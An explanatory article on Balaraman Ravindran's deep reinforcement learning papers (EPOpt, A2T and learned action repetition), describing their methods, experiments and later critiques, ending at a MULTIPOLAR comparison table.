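# Balaraman Ravindran's deep reinforcement learning papers: EPOpt, A2T and learned action repetition

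## The papers and the reinforcement learning they build on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program learns in a neural network. Between 2015 and 2017, Balaraman Ravindran, a reinforcement learning researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote five papers in this area with students and collaborators. EPOpt trains a decision rule on the worst cases from many simulators. A2T chooses among earlier solutions state by state. DFDQN, Dynamic Action Repetition (DAR) and FiGAR let a program decide how long to repeat an action. All five modify learning algorithms that other researchers had already shown to work.

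Ravindran likes to explain reinforcement learning with the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. A parent shouts a warning or claps, but nobody tells the child which leg to push down at a given tilt and speed. In a 2017 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *SDS 079*, he called this evaluative feedback, meaning that the learner finds out how well an attempt went but has to work out alone what to change.

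### A robot that learns to hop

The hopper is a standard test problem in which the same ingredients take a precise form. It is a flat simulated figure with four body parts and three motorised joints, and its task is to hop forward as fast as it can without falling over. Simulated time moves in short steps. At each step the learning program, which researchers call the agent, receives the state: twelve numbers that describe the positions and velocities of the body. It responds with an action, here three numbers for the torques at the joints. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a new state and a reward. In the version that EPOpt uses, the reward for one step is

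r = v − 0.001‖a‖² + 1

where v is the forward speed, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques (a small charge for effort) and the 1 is a bonus for still being upright. The episode ends when the torso sinks too low or tips too far, or after 1,000 steps. The record of all its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

The return is the total reward over an episode. A hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects about 1,000, from the bonus alone. If it travels at speed 2 and stays up, it collects nearly 3,000. If it lunges at speed 3 and falls after 100 steps, it collects only about 400, even though its reward per step was the highest of the three. The agent therefore can't just choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

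A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In EPOpt it is a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, that turns the twelve numbers of the state into torques. Many policies are partly random. The network outputs probabilities and the agent draws an action from them, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Suppose the hopper is coming down from a jump. Stretching the leg might lead to a clean landing and 2,000 more units of reward, while folding it might lead to a fall and only 20 more. These are the two actions' values in that state. An agent with access to these values would need no separate policy, because it could pick the action with the larger value.

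### Deep Q-networks and policy gradients

Q-learning estimates action values from experience. It relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the expected sum of the immediate reward r and the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, approximates Q with a neural network that takes in the screen of a video game and outputs one value per joystick action. After each step the agent computes r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between this target and its current estimate. Training this way tends to be unstable, because adjusting the network also changes the target. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran,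 2016), the DFDQN paper, describes the two standard remedies. A separate, older copy of the network computes the targets, and the agent trains on random samples from a memory of past steps, since consecutive steps are too similar. To explore, the agent acts at random, at first on every step and later on one step in ten. DQN suits games with few actions, such as the submarine game Seaquest, which has 18, but not the hopper, whose torques vary continuously, because no network can list a value for each of infinitely many actions.

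Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent runs an episode and nudges the weights θ of its policy network by

Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂θ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken at step t, R is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return so far, and α sets the step size. The update makes every action in an episode more likely if the return was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. But a good episode may contain bad moves, and the update makes those more likely too. Actor-critic methods reduce this problem by training a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s), the return to expect from state s under the current policy. The policy network, or actor, can then learn at every step from the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive when an action turned out better than the critic had estimated.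 Rajendran, Prasanna and colleagues (2015) build their method on both kinds of update in *ADAAPT*, the first version of the A2T paper.

Four algorithms from this family recur in the papers. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams proposed in 1992, is the plain update above, with no critic. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the agent in parallel and pools what they learn. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far each update moves the policy, so one unlucky batch of trajectories cannot ruin it. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains an actor that outputs one exact action, such as a set of torques, and a critic that estimates the action's Q-value. EPOpt uses TRPO for its policy updates, and the FiGAR experiments extend A3C, TRPO and DDPG.

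Little of the underlying theory was new. Ravindran pointed out on the podcast that the field's first paper, in 1983, already had an actor, a critic and a neural network. He said that with deep learning, "the wheel as was drawn on paper now actually runs."

### Atari games and MuJoCo

Most of the experiments use one of two test beds. The first, the Arcade Learning Environment, emulates games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees only the screen, a 210 × 160 pixel image that changes 60 times a second, and its reward comes from the game's score. DQN shrinks each image to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the latest four, because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving. The games require quite different skills. Pong requires quick, precise paddle movements and ends with a score between −21 and 21. In Seaquest, the player has to shoot enemies, dodge them and surface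 for oxygen before it runs out.

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. It simulates both the hopper and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joint torques to control. Both bodies are hard to control because forces change abruptly whenever a foot lands. MuJoCo is convenient for testing robustness because an experimenter can make the torso heavier or the floor more slippery by changing a number, then measure how a policy trained under the old value performs.

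Both test beds make practice easy. Ravindran attributed the field's success in games to this, telling the journalist Sriram Sharma (2018) in *Wizard of AI* that games make it easy to collect repeated experience and tune an algorithm's parameters. On the podcast a year earlier, he had said more bluntly that reinforcement learning was largely confined to small game domains for twenty years, and that deep reinforcement learning had allowed it to move to large ones. He also pointed to uses outside games, including helicopter control and his own work on bank loans. Still, good scores on Atari or MuJoCo are weak evidence about settings where experience is hard to collect and mistakes do harm.

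### What the standard algorithms did badly

Agents are trained in simulators because they need more practice than they could safely get in the real world. TRPO needs more than 20,000 trajectories to learn to hop well from a random network, and a physical robot would not survive that many falls. Ravindran made the same point to Sriram Sharma about self-driving cars. A car that learned from raw reward alone would have to run over pedestrians to learn that this is bad, which he called "nonsense"; his group was instead learning from the recorded trajectories of other drivers. A simulator removes the danger but is never an exact copy of the world. The simulated robot's torso may be a little too light or the floor too rough, and a policy trained only there may depend on exactly those values. *EPOpt* (2016) addresses this mismatch between the source, where the agent trains, and the target, where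 it has to perform.

Another way to reduce the practice an agent needs is to reuse what it has learned on earlier tasks, but reuse can also hurt performance. If a hopper has learned to travel backwards and its next task is to go forwards, starting from the old policy means unlearning it first. Rajendran and colleagues call transfer negative when an agent that uses its earlier learning does worse on a chosen measure than one that learns the target task from scratch. The measure could be performance at the very start or the time taken to reach a set level. Before 2015, most methods avoided negative transfer by assuming that someone could guarantee in advance that the old and new tasks were related. An old solution may also be right for one part of the new task and wrong for the rest, so an agent that must accept or reject it whole either keeps the wrong part or loses the useful one.

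DQN repeats each action for four frames before it chooses again, so at 60 frames a second it makes 15 decisions a second, whatever is happening on the screen. Short repeats take more computation, because every decision means running a large network, and they force the agent to learn what to do in many states where it could have continued its previous action. Long repeats stop it from reacting quickly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with Seaquest. A submarine deep under water and low on oxygen needs a long, unbroken run of "up", but one with enemies closing in at several depths needs to switch direction quickly. No fixed repeat length suits both situations, and the best compromise differs between games. In earlier experiments with another learning method, an agent did best at Seaquest when it held each action for 180 frames, or three seconds, whereas short repeats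 worked better in Pong. Ravindran summed up the group's answer for Sriram Sharma: "don't just pick an action, also pick a duration for the action."

### Who wrote the papers

Ravindran came to reinforcement learning through neuroscience. As a master's student in Bangalore in the 1990s, he read about experiments on monkeys in which temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning rule, explained how the brain chemical dopamine varied as the animals learned. He took his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, one of the field's founders, and has taught at IIT Madras since 2004. In his doctoral work he studied when one decision problem counts as similar to another, a question every transfer method has to address in some form. By 2023 he headed IIT Madras's Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (RBCDSAI), according to RBCDSAI's *Reinforcement Learning*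 page. He has since worked on responsible AI and chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines of 2025.

Ravindran is not the first author of any of the five papers. Aravind Lakshminarayanan and Sahil Sharma, both students at IIT Madras, share first authorship of DFDQN. The same three authors then extended the idea beyond DQN in *Dynamic Action Repetition for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (DAR; Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran, 2017), and Sharma led the work on FiGAR. According to *TempoRL* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, DAR gives an agent with a fixed list of actions two possible durations, while FiGAR trains one policy for the action and another for its duration, and also works with continuous actions such as torques.

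Janarthanan Rajendran, another IIT Madras student, began A2T with Prasanna P, Ravindran and Mitesh Khapra, who was then at IBM Research in India and later joined IIT Madras. Lakshminarayanan joined for the 2017 version as joint first author with Rajendran. EPOpt involved the most collaboration outside the institute. Its first author, Aravind Rajeswaran, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who had studied at IIT Madras, and its last author was Sergey Levine, a specialist in robot learning at the University of California, Berkeley.

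| Paper | Authors | First posted on arXiv | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (at first ADAAPT) | Rajendran, Lakshminarayanan, Khapra, Prasanna, Ravindran | October 2015 | ICLR 2017 |
| DFDQN | Lakshminarayanan, Sharma, Ravindran | May 2016 | IJCAI 2016 workshop |
| EPOpt | Rajeswaran, Ghotra, Ravindran, Levine | 5 October 2016 | ICLR 2017 |
| DAR | Lakshminarayanan, Sharma, Ravindran | None (published 13 February 2017) | AAAI 2017 |
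| FiGAR | Sharma, Lakshminarayanan, Ravindran | February 2017 | ICLR 2017 |

AAAI and IJCAI are long-established general conferences on artificial intelligence. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, was devoted to deep learning and only in its fifth year in 2017. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview*, it received 490 submissions and accepted 198 (40%), 183 as posters and 15 as talks. Another 47 went to the workshop track, and 245 were rejected. EPOpt, A2T and FiGAR were all accepted as posters. FiGAR appeared in the poster session on the afternoon of Monday 24 April in Toulon, A2T on Tuesday morning and EPOpt on Tuesday afternoon (ICLR, *Conference Poster Sessions*, 2017).

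## EPOpt: training a policy on the worst cases of many simulators

Robot builders seldom know the exact mass and friction values to use in a simulator, but they can usually give a plausible range. EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) trains one policy on simulators drawn from the whole range, and updates it mainly using the simulators where it performs worst. Robustness here means that the policy performs well without knowing the target system's physical parameters, even when they differ from any single guess.

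### One round of training

Training starts from a probability distribution over simulator parameters. For the hopper, *EPOpt* varies four of them: torso mass, ground friction, damping in the foot joint and joint inertia. Torso mass, for example, follows a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters, which gives 240 slightly different hoppers.
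2. Run the current policy for one episode in each and record the returns.
3. Keep the worst fraction ε of the trajectories and discard the rest. With ε = 0.1, 24 remain.
4. Update the policy with one TRPO step, using only those 24.

The next iteration draws 240 new hoppers. Rajeswaran's team calls this adversarial training, although there is no opponent and the only adversarial part is the selection in step 3. Other policy gradient methods can replace TRPO in step 4, but the policy learned much less well when the team tried REINFORCE.

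Write η(θ, p) for the expected return of a policy with weights θ in a simulator with parameters p. The objective is to choose θ so as to maximise

E[ η(θ, p) | η(θ, p) ≤ y ], where P( η(θ, p) ≤ y ) = ε

The expression is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction ε of simulators, which the cutoff y separates from the rest. It equals the average over all simulators at ε = 1 and approaches the return in the single worst simulator as ε approaches 0. Classical robust control maximises that worst-case return.

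The algorithm only approximates this objective. The objective ranks simulators by expected return, which would take many episodes in each one to estimate, but the algorithm runs one episode per simulator and ranks the trajectories. Suppose hopper A always returns 2,000, while hopper B returns 3,300 nine times in ten and 300 the tenth time, when a random action trips it. B has the higher expected return, 3,000, but its unlucky trajectory ranks below all of A's. So some of the 24 retained trajectories come from hoppers with difficult physics, and others come from easier hoppers that had bad luck. Ranking trajectories also sets a stricter standard, because the worst tenth of trajectories can never have a higher average return than the worst tenth of simulators.

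### Warm-up and baseline

Training on only the worst trajectories from the start made learning unstable. An untrained policy falls over in nearly every simulator, so its worst 24 trajectories offer little to learn from. The team therefore starts with ε = 1, so that the policy can learn from examples of good hopping, and lowers ε later. In the main hopper experiment, the first 100 iterations used all 240 trajectories and the last 100 used only the worst 24.

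The baseline b in the policy gradient update ordinarily reduces noise, but with CVaR the gradient is biased without one, as Aviv Tamar and colleagues had shown in 2015. For example, the hopper's returns are almost always positive because it gets a bonus for staying upright, so without a baseline the update would make all 24 bad trajectories more likely. EPOpt fits a linear baseline to the retained trajectories alone. When the team left it out after the warm-up, performance dropped very quickly.

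### Correcting the simulators with target data

The initial range may itself be wrong. EPOpt can correct it by running the robust policy for an episode in the target and applying Bayes' rule to the recorded trajectory τ:

P(p | τ) ∝ P(p) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, p)

Parameter values gain probability if a simulator using them would be likely to reproduce the target's moves from each state to the next. The program samples many candidate values, weights each by this formula (with a correction for how it drew the sample) and fits a new bell curve to the weighted candidates. Robust training then continues on the new distribution. The method needs a lot of computation when there are many parameters, and sampling from the initial distribution works poorly if that distribution nearly rules out the true values. Among later methods for estimating the parameters, BayesSim (2019) trains a neural network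 to infer them from simulated trajectories and needs no explicit likelihood.

### What the hopper and half-cheetah experiments found

The simplest experiment varied only torso mass. TRPO policies trained at a mass of 3, 6 or 9 made the hopper fall when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with EPOpt at ε = 0.1 did well at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss in performance at any of them.

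The team then varied all four parameters and tested the policies on a grid of combinations. The single-simulator policy in the table was trained with TRPO at the parameters' mean values.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
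| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from the ensemble alone, which nearly doubles it. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rises less, from 1198 to 1618, so the policy still fails on some combinations. At ε = 0.05, both the mean and the 10th percentile are lower than at 0.1, perhaps because each update then uses only 12 trajectories. For the half-cheetah, the paper gives heat maps of return instead of a table, and they show a similar pattern.

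Another experiment tested robustness to what the team calls unmodeled effects. All the training hoppers had a torso mass of 6 and differed only in friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. That is encouraging, but torso mass is an ordinary simulator parameter that the team held fixed. A real robot also differs from its simulator in ways that no parameter describes, such as cables that stretch or sensors that lag.

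In the adaptation experiment, the target hopper had a mass and friction far from the likely values in the initial distribution. After five episodes in the target, the return was above 2,500, which roughly means hopping to the end of the episode without a fall. Eleven episodes were enough for a good policy, while TRPO needs 20,000 or more from scratch. This comparison counts only episodes in the target, but a single 200-iteration run of robust training uses 48,000 simulated trajectories, so EPOpt reduces risky practice in the target, not the total amount of practice. The target was also a MuJoCo hopper, and some setting of the two varied parameters matched it exactly. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

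### The challenge from Packer and colleagues

Results on two locomotion tasks are weak evidence that a method works generally. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues tested EPOpt on six tasks: the classic control problems CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, and versions of the half-cheetah and hopper. Each task had one version with fixed physical parameters, one with parameters drawn at random from a range around the defaults, and one with parameters drawn from more extreme values outside that range. They trained on each version, tested on all three and counted how often the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. "Interpolation" meant success when both training and testing used the random version. "Extrapolation" combined the results of training on the fixed version and testing on the random or extreme one, and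 of training on the random version and testing on the extreme one.

They built EPOpt on two standard algorithms, A2C (a synchronous relative of A3C) and PPO (a simpler successor to TRPO), and gave each either a plain feed-forward network or a recurrent one with memory. Their main conclusion was that the ordinary algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. EPOpt mostly failed to learn with A2C or with the recurrent network. With PPO and the feed-forward network, however, it raised average interpolation from 70.6% to 85.2%, the best result in the study. It also raised average extrapolation from 48.4% to 59.3%, but plain A2C reached 63.7%. The gains came almost entirely from the tasks with continuous actions.

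| Task | Actions | Interpolation, PPO → EPOpt-PPO | Extrapolation, PPO → EPOpt-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Discrete | 100.0% → 99.5% | 86.2% → 73.6% |
| MountainCar | Discrete | 84.1% → 84.9% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| Acrobot | Discrete | 72.8% → 69.2% | 64.9% → 65.1% |
| Pendulum | Continuous | 31.8% → 77.3% | 0.0% → 54.7% |
| Half-cheetah | Continuous | 95.0% → 99.3% | 38.5% → 53.4% |
| Hopper | Continuous | 39.7% → 80.8% | 10.4% → 21.4% |

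Packer and colleagues inferred that continuous actions are important for EPOpt's success, but the discrete tasks may have left less to gain. Plain A2C and PPO with the feed-forward network reached nearly the same interpolation scores, about 84% on MountainCar and 73% on Acrobot, possibly because the remaining settings were too hard for any policy. The large improvements on Pendulum and the hopper also varied widely between the five training runs.

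These results don't count against training on ensembles. Training an ordinary algorithm on the random version of a task is much like running EPOpt at ε = 1, and it did fairly well under similar conditions, whereas policies trained on fixed parameters usually got much worse when the parameters changed. The study does cast doubt on the worst-case step, but it did not test that step in isolation. Plain A2C updates its network every 5 to 15 time steps, while EPOpt-A2C updated it once per 100 complete episodes, or 150 times in all. EPOpt-A2C scored zero on five of the six tasks even with fixed parameters, and worst-case selection was off for the first 10,000 of its 15,000 episodes, so the rare updates are a likelier cause of the failure. Once selection was on, the policy learned from only 500 retained trajectories, compared with 2,400 in the original hopper experiment.

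Another problem with the extrapolation score is that two of its three parts come from training on fixed parameters, where EPOpt has no ensemble to select from. The favourable PPO results may not be due to the worst-case step alone, because EPOpt-PPO also used larger batches than plain PPO. A run with the same larger batches and ε = 1 throughout would have isolated the effect of the worst-case step, but the study did not include one.

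### Ensembles on a physical robot

Rajeswaran also helped run an early test of the ensemble part of EPOpt on real robots. In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018) used three small robot arms as fingers to push a cylinder along a path without grasping it. They trained one policy in a simulator with the cylinder's true mass of 0.34 kg, one with a wrong mass of 0.4 kg, and one on an ensemble of simulators with masses centred on 0.4 kg and a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. They then ran all three policies on the real arms without further training.

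The average distance from the moving target point was 2.33 cm with the right mass, 3.4 cm with the wrong one and 2.52 cm with the ensemble. Varying the mass thus removed about four fifths of the extra error caused by the wrong mass, even though the true mass lay two standard deviations from the ensemble's centre. The test covered only ten runs per policy and one deliberately wrong parameter. Lowrey and colleagues did not use worst-case selection, so their result supports EPOpt only at ε = 1. They named EPOpt's adaptation step as the natural extension of their work.

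### The cost of learning only from failures

Ravindran's group applied the worst-case objective to imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's recorded trajectories instead of learning from a reward. In 2017 Anirban Santara, Abhishek Naik, Ravindran and colleagues found that agents trained with a leading method, generative adversarial imitation learning, were more prone to very bad episodes than the expert. Their algorithm, RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning), added the CVaR of trajectory costs to the training objective and reduced that risk. RAIL doesn't use an ensemble of simulators, so the bad cases all come from a single environment.

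Both algorithms inherit a weakness of CVaR, which uses only the worst cases and therefore only a small part of the data. At ε = 0.1, EPOpt simulates 240 trajectories and discards the 216 most successful. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formally analyzes the resulting problem, which it calls "blindness to success". Suppose the worst 30% of trajectories all score exactly zero and training uses only the worst 10%. Every retained trajectory then has the same return, so the gradient vanishes and the policy doesn't change, however well some of the discarded trajectories went. The remedy is to start with all the trajectories and gradually reduce the fraction used. EPOpt's warm-up, found by trial and error six years earlier, makes the same change abruptly.

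Other remedies change what the policy learns from. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) mixes an ordinary policy with an adjustable one. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), this helps mainly when the cautious action and the ordinary action are the same in most states. *Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every trajectory but capping returns at a threshold. In EPOpt, this would let all 240 hoppers contribute to each update, while the policy would get no extra reward for exceeding the threshold on the easy ones.

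### Domain randomisation and robust training in 2025 and 2026

Training on randomly varied simulators is now called domain randomisation. It has become the standard way to make simulator-trained robot policies robust, according to *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026). Most of this work maximises the average return, as EPOpt does at ε = 1. One example is *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on controlling vibrations in vehicle powertrains. EPOpt draws new simulators at every iteration, which has some theoretical support. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) showed that, for a simple class of linear control problems, fresh draws give better and more consistent controllers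 than a fixed set of simulators.

Researchers still have to judge how widely to vary the simulators. In experiments in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow variation often improved performance near the default conditions, and broader variation could undo part of the gain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. EPOpt's Bayesian update does this automatically by narrowing the distribution of simulators as target data come in.

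Recent papers also continue to support looking beyond average performance. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats EPOpt's objection that domain randomisation does not explicitly account for the worst outcomes. In *Fast and Robust* (2025), a method that picks its training simulators by predicted difficulty and diversity beat ordinary averaging on the worst cases by more than 8% in each of three randomised control tasks, and by 73% in one.

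Kim and Sreenath (2026) tested EPOpt directly against newer methods, including their own method, RAPO, in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. The comparison also included *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, or RARL, a rival approach from 2017 that treats modelling errors as extra forces and trains the policy against an adversary that applies them. A simulated quadrotor had to carry a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed at most 0.25 kg and the cable was at most 0.5 m long. The harder test doubled both limits and the range of random disturbances.

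| Method | Error in training range | Error in harder test | Crashes in harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

In the harder test, EPOpt was far more robust than plain PPO but performed about the same as domain randomisation. Its error was slightly lower than domain randomisation's and its crash rate slightly higher, but these results come from only 20 episodes, and the errors exclude flights that crashed. EPOpt was also the least accurate of the five under familiar conditions, where its caution reduced performance more than the hopper experiments had suggested.

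RAPO keeps EPOpt's emphasis on difficult simulators but replaces the sharp cutoff with a weight for each simulator k:

wₖ ∝ ρₖ exp(−β hₖ)

Here ρₖ is the simulator's initial weight, hₖ is the critic's estimate of how well the policy does in it, and β controls how much extra weight hard simulators get. Easy simulators count for less but stay in the training set. Because hₖ is an average over many states, one unlucky episode cannot make an easy simulator look hard. RAPO also trains a second network that shifts the learning targets towards bad outcomes within each simulator. In Kim and Sreenath's tests on a simulated two-legged walker, removing either the reweighting or the second network made the policy less robust.

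## A2T: choosing among earlier solutions state by state

A2T (Attend, Adapt and Transfer) is for an agent that already has solutions to other tasks but doesn't know which will help with a new one. The agent mixes these solutions with one it learns from scratch, and a neural network sets the proportions separately in each state. To be robust, the method should not let a bad earlier solution leave the agent worse off than it would be with none.

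In the paper's tennis example, a player learns from two experts, one with a strong forehand and the other with a strong backhand, and should follow whichever expert suits the incoming ball. Rajendran and colleagues call this selective transfer. A player who copied the forehand expert's every stroke would also pick up a poor backhand, which could cause negative transfer. Most earlier methods chose one source for a whole task or episode, so they could not switch between experts during a rally.

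The 2015 version, ADAAPT, mixed only policies and used only small artificial worlds. *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (Rajendran, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) added Q-values and Atari games. The sources and the target must have the same states and actions, which is why the full title ends with "in the Same Domain".

### The weighted mixture

A2T has three parts. The source solutions are networks trained on earlier tasks, and their weights stay fixed. The base network starts with random weights and learns the target task. The attention network takes in the current state s and outputs one weight for each solution. The agent acts on the weighted sum

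K(s) = w₀(s) K₀(s) + w₁(s) K₁(s) + … + w_N(s) K_N(s)

where K₀ is the base network's output and K₁ to K_N are those of the N sources. The attention network first computes a score eᵢ(s) for each solution, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ(s) = exp(eᵢ(s)) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ(s))

Suppose two sources choose action 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 in some state, and the base network chooses it with probability 0.5. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75. In a state where the second source is more useful, the first two weights might be swapped, and the same three probabilities would then combine to 0.33.

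The team also tried training the source networks along with the rest, but found it better to keep them fixed. Training can erase what made a source useful before the attention network has given it any weight.

### Training the base network on every action

The attention network learns from the mixture's results, through the same policy gradient or Q-learning updates as an ordinary agent. After each action, A2T updates the base network as if that network alone had chosen the action. If these updates came through the mixture, they would shrink along with the base network's weight, and an agent that relied on a good source would barely train its base network. With separate updates, the base network gradually copies each source in the states where that source works well. After training, it can run without the other networks.

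In the policy version, this shortcut is not an exact policy gradient, because the actions come from the mixture rather than the base network's policy. Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by any policy, so the shortcut suits it better.

Mixing Q-values has a different weakness because the result depends on their scale. Suppose the base network, with a weight of 0.9, assigns 2.0 to "up" and 2.5 to "down", while a bad source with a weight of 0.1 assigns them 10 and 0. The mixture assigns 2.8 to "up" and 2.25 to "down", so the bad source changes the preferred action from "down" to "up". In the policy version, a source with a weight of 0.1 cannot change an action's probability by more than 0.1. The Atari experiments reduced the problem by clipping rewards, as DQN does, which keeps values from different games on more similar scales.

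### Experiments in small worlds and Atari games

The simplest test was a chain of positions in which the agent started at either end and had to reach a point in between. One source had learned to walk the whole chain leftwards and the other rightwards, so each was right on only one side of the goal. After training, the attention network gave the leftward source almost no weight in the left half of the chain and the rightward source almost none in the right half. The base network had a high weight everywhere, because by then it had learned the task.

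In the puddle worlds, the agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 points and loses points for stepping in puddles. Rajendran and colleagues made a harmful source by solving the target task and reversing the sign of the weights in the network's last layer. A2T with this source learned as well as an agent starting from scratch. They used the solution to the target task itself as a helpful source, which made learning faster. Adding the harmful source alongside it made almost no difference. In a less artificial test, two sources came from grids with different puddles and goals, and A2T still benefited somewhat from them.

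The team recreated the tennis example in Pong by training one expert with the ball hidden in the upper part of the agent's half of the screen and another with it hidden in the lower part. The experts scored 9.2 and 8 on their own, and the attention mixture scored 17.2. In a similar test on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the experts scored 42.2 and 39.8 and the mixture scored 94.5.

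One harmful source for Pong was an expert at Inverse-Pong, a version with the rewards reversed. The other was an expert at Freeway, an unrelated game about crossing a road. Freeway could serve as a source because both games have three actions and DQN shrinks their screens to the same format. A2T still learned Pong when given either source. It benefited from a partly trained Pong expert that scored only 8, and went on to score higher.

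The attention weights also shifted during training. When a good expert was available, the base network had the most weight at first, then the expert did, and then the base network did again once it had learned to play well.

In the most demanding Atari test, rewards were scarce because the agent stored only one in ten of the steps on which it won or lost a point. Learning from scratch was still slow after 20 training epochs. A2T learned much faster when given one good and one harmful expert. An agent that fine-tuned the harmful expert's network had made little progress by the end.

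### Actor-Mimic and progressive networks

Rajendran and colleagues compare A2T with two other ways of reusing deep networks. One is Actor-Mimic, published by Emilio Parisotto, Jimmy Ba and Ruslan Salakhutdinov in 2015, which trains one network to imitate experts at several games and then fine-tunes it on a new game. Fine-tuning has to overwrite whatever doesn't fit the new game, and Verma, Nallarasan and Ravindran point out in *Generalized Adaptive Transfer Network* (2025) that it sometimes produced negative transfer. A2T's base network starts from scratch, so it has nothing to overwrite, and A2T can reduce the weight of an unhelpful source.

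*Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) also keeps old networks fixed. It adds a new network for each task and connects it to the hidden layers of the earlier ones, so the new network can reuse visual features even when the old actions are wrong. A2T can't do that, because it uses only the sources' final outputs. But it doesn't need access to their internals, so a source could be a hand-written program.

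### Does A2T avoid negative transfer?

The evidence that A2T avoids negative transfer is experimental, and no theorem guarantees it. The Atari curves average only two random seeds, and each shows the better of two learning rates. The team constructed most of the sources, and the harmful ones were probably easy to detect. A network with reversed weights is wrong almost everywhere, so the attention network can reject it without distinguishing between states. A source that is usually right but occasionally disastrous would be a harder test. The most helpful source was a solution to the target task, which an agent facing a new task would not have.

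A2T does not protect the agent from a harmful source until the attention network has learned which source is bad. An untrained attention network gives all solutions roughly equal weights, so at first about half of the agent's actions come from the harmful source if there is one, and about four fifths come from harmful sources if there are four. A policy that heads straight for the puddles can do worse than random movement. This could count as negative transfer under the paper's definition, which allows initial performance as the measure. In a simulator this wastes some training time, but on a physical robot it could cause damage.

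Two other groups tested A2T on harder sources. Barekatain, Yonetani and Hamaya (2019), in *MULTIPOLAR*, gave it four policies trained on versions of the same task with different physical parameters, much like the ensemble in EPOpt. They repeated this across 100 target versions of each of six tasks, for 900 A2T runs per task. The table shows the average return over all of training, so faster learning raises the score.

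| Task | From scratch | A2T | MULTIPOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 291 | 281 | 299 |
| Acrobot | −111 | −120 | −96 |
| LunarLander | 216 | 226 | 246 |
| Hopper | 92 | 126 | 283 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 1500 | 1361 | 1744 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 409 | 458 | 588 |

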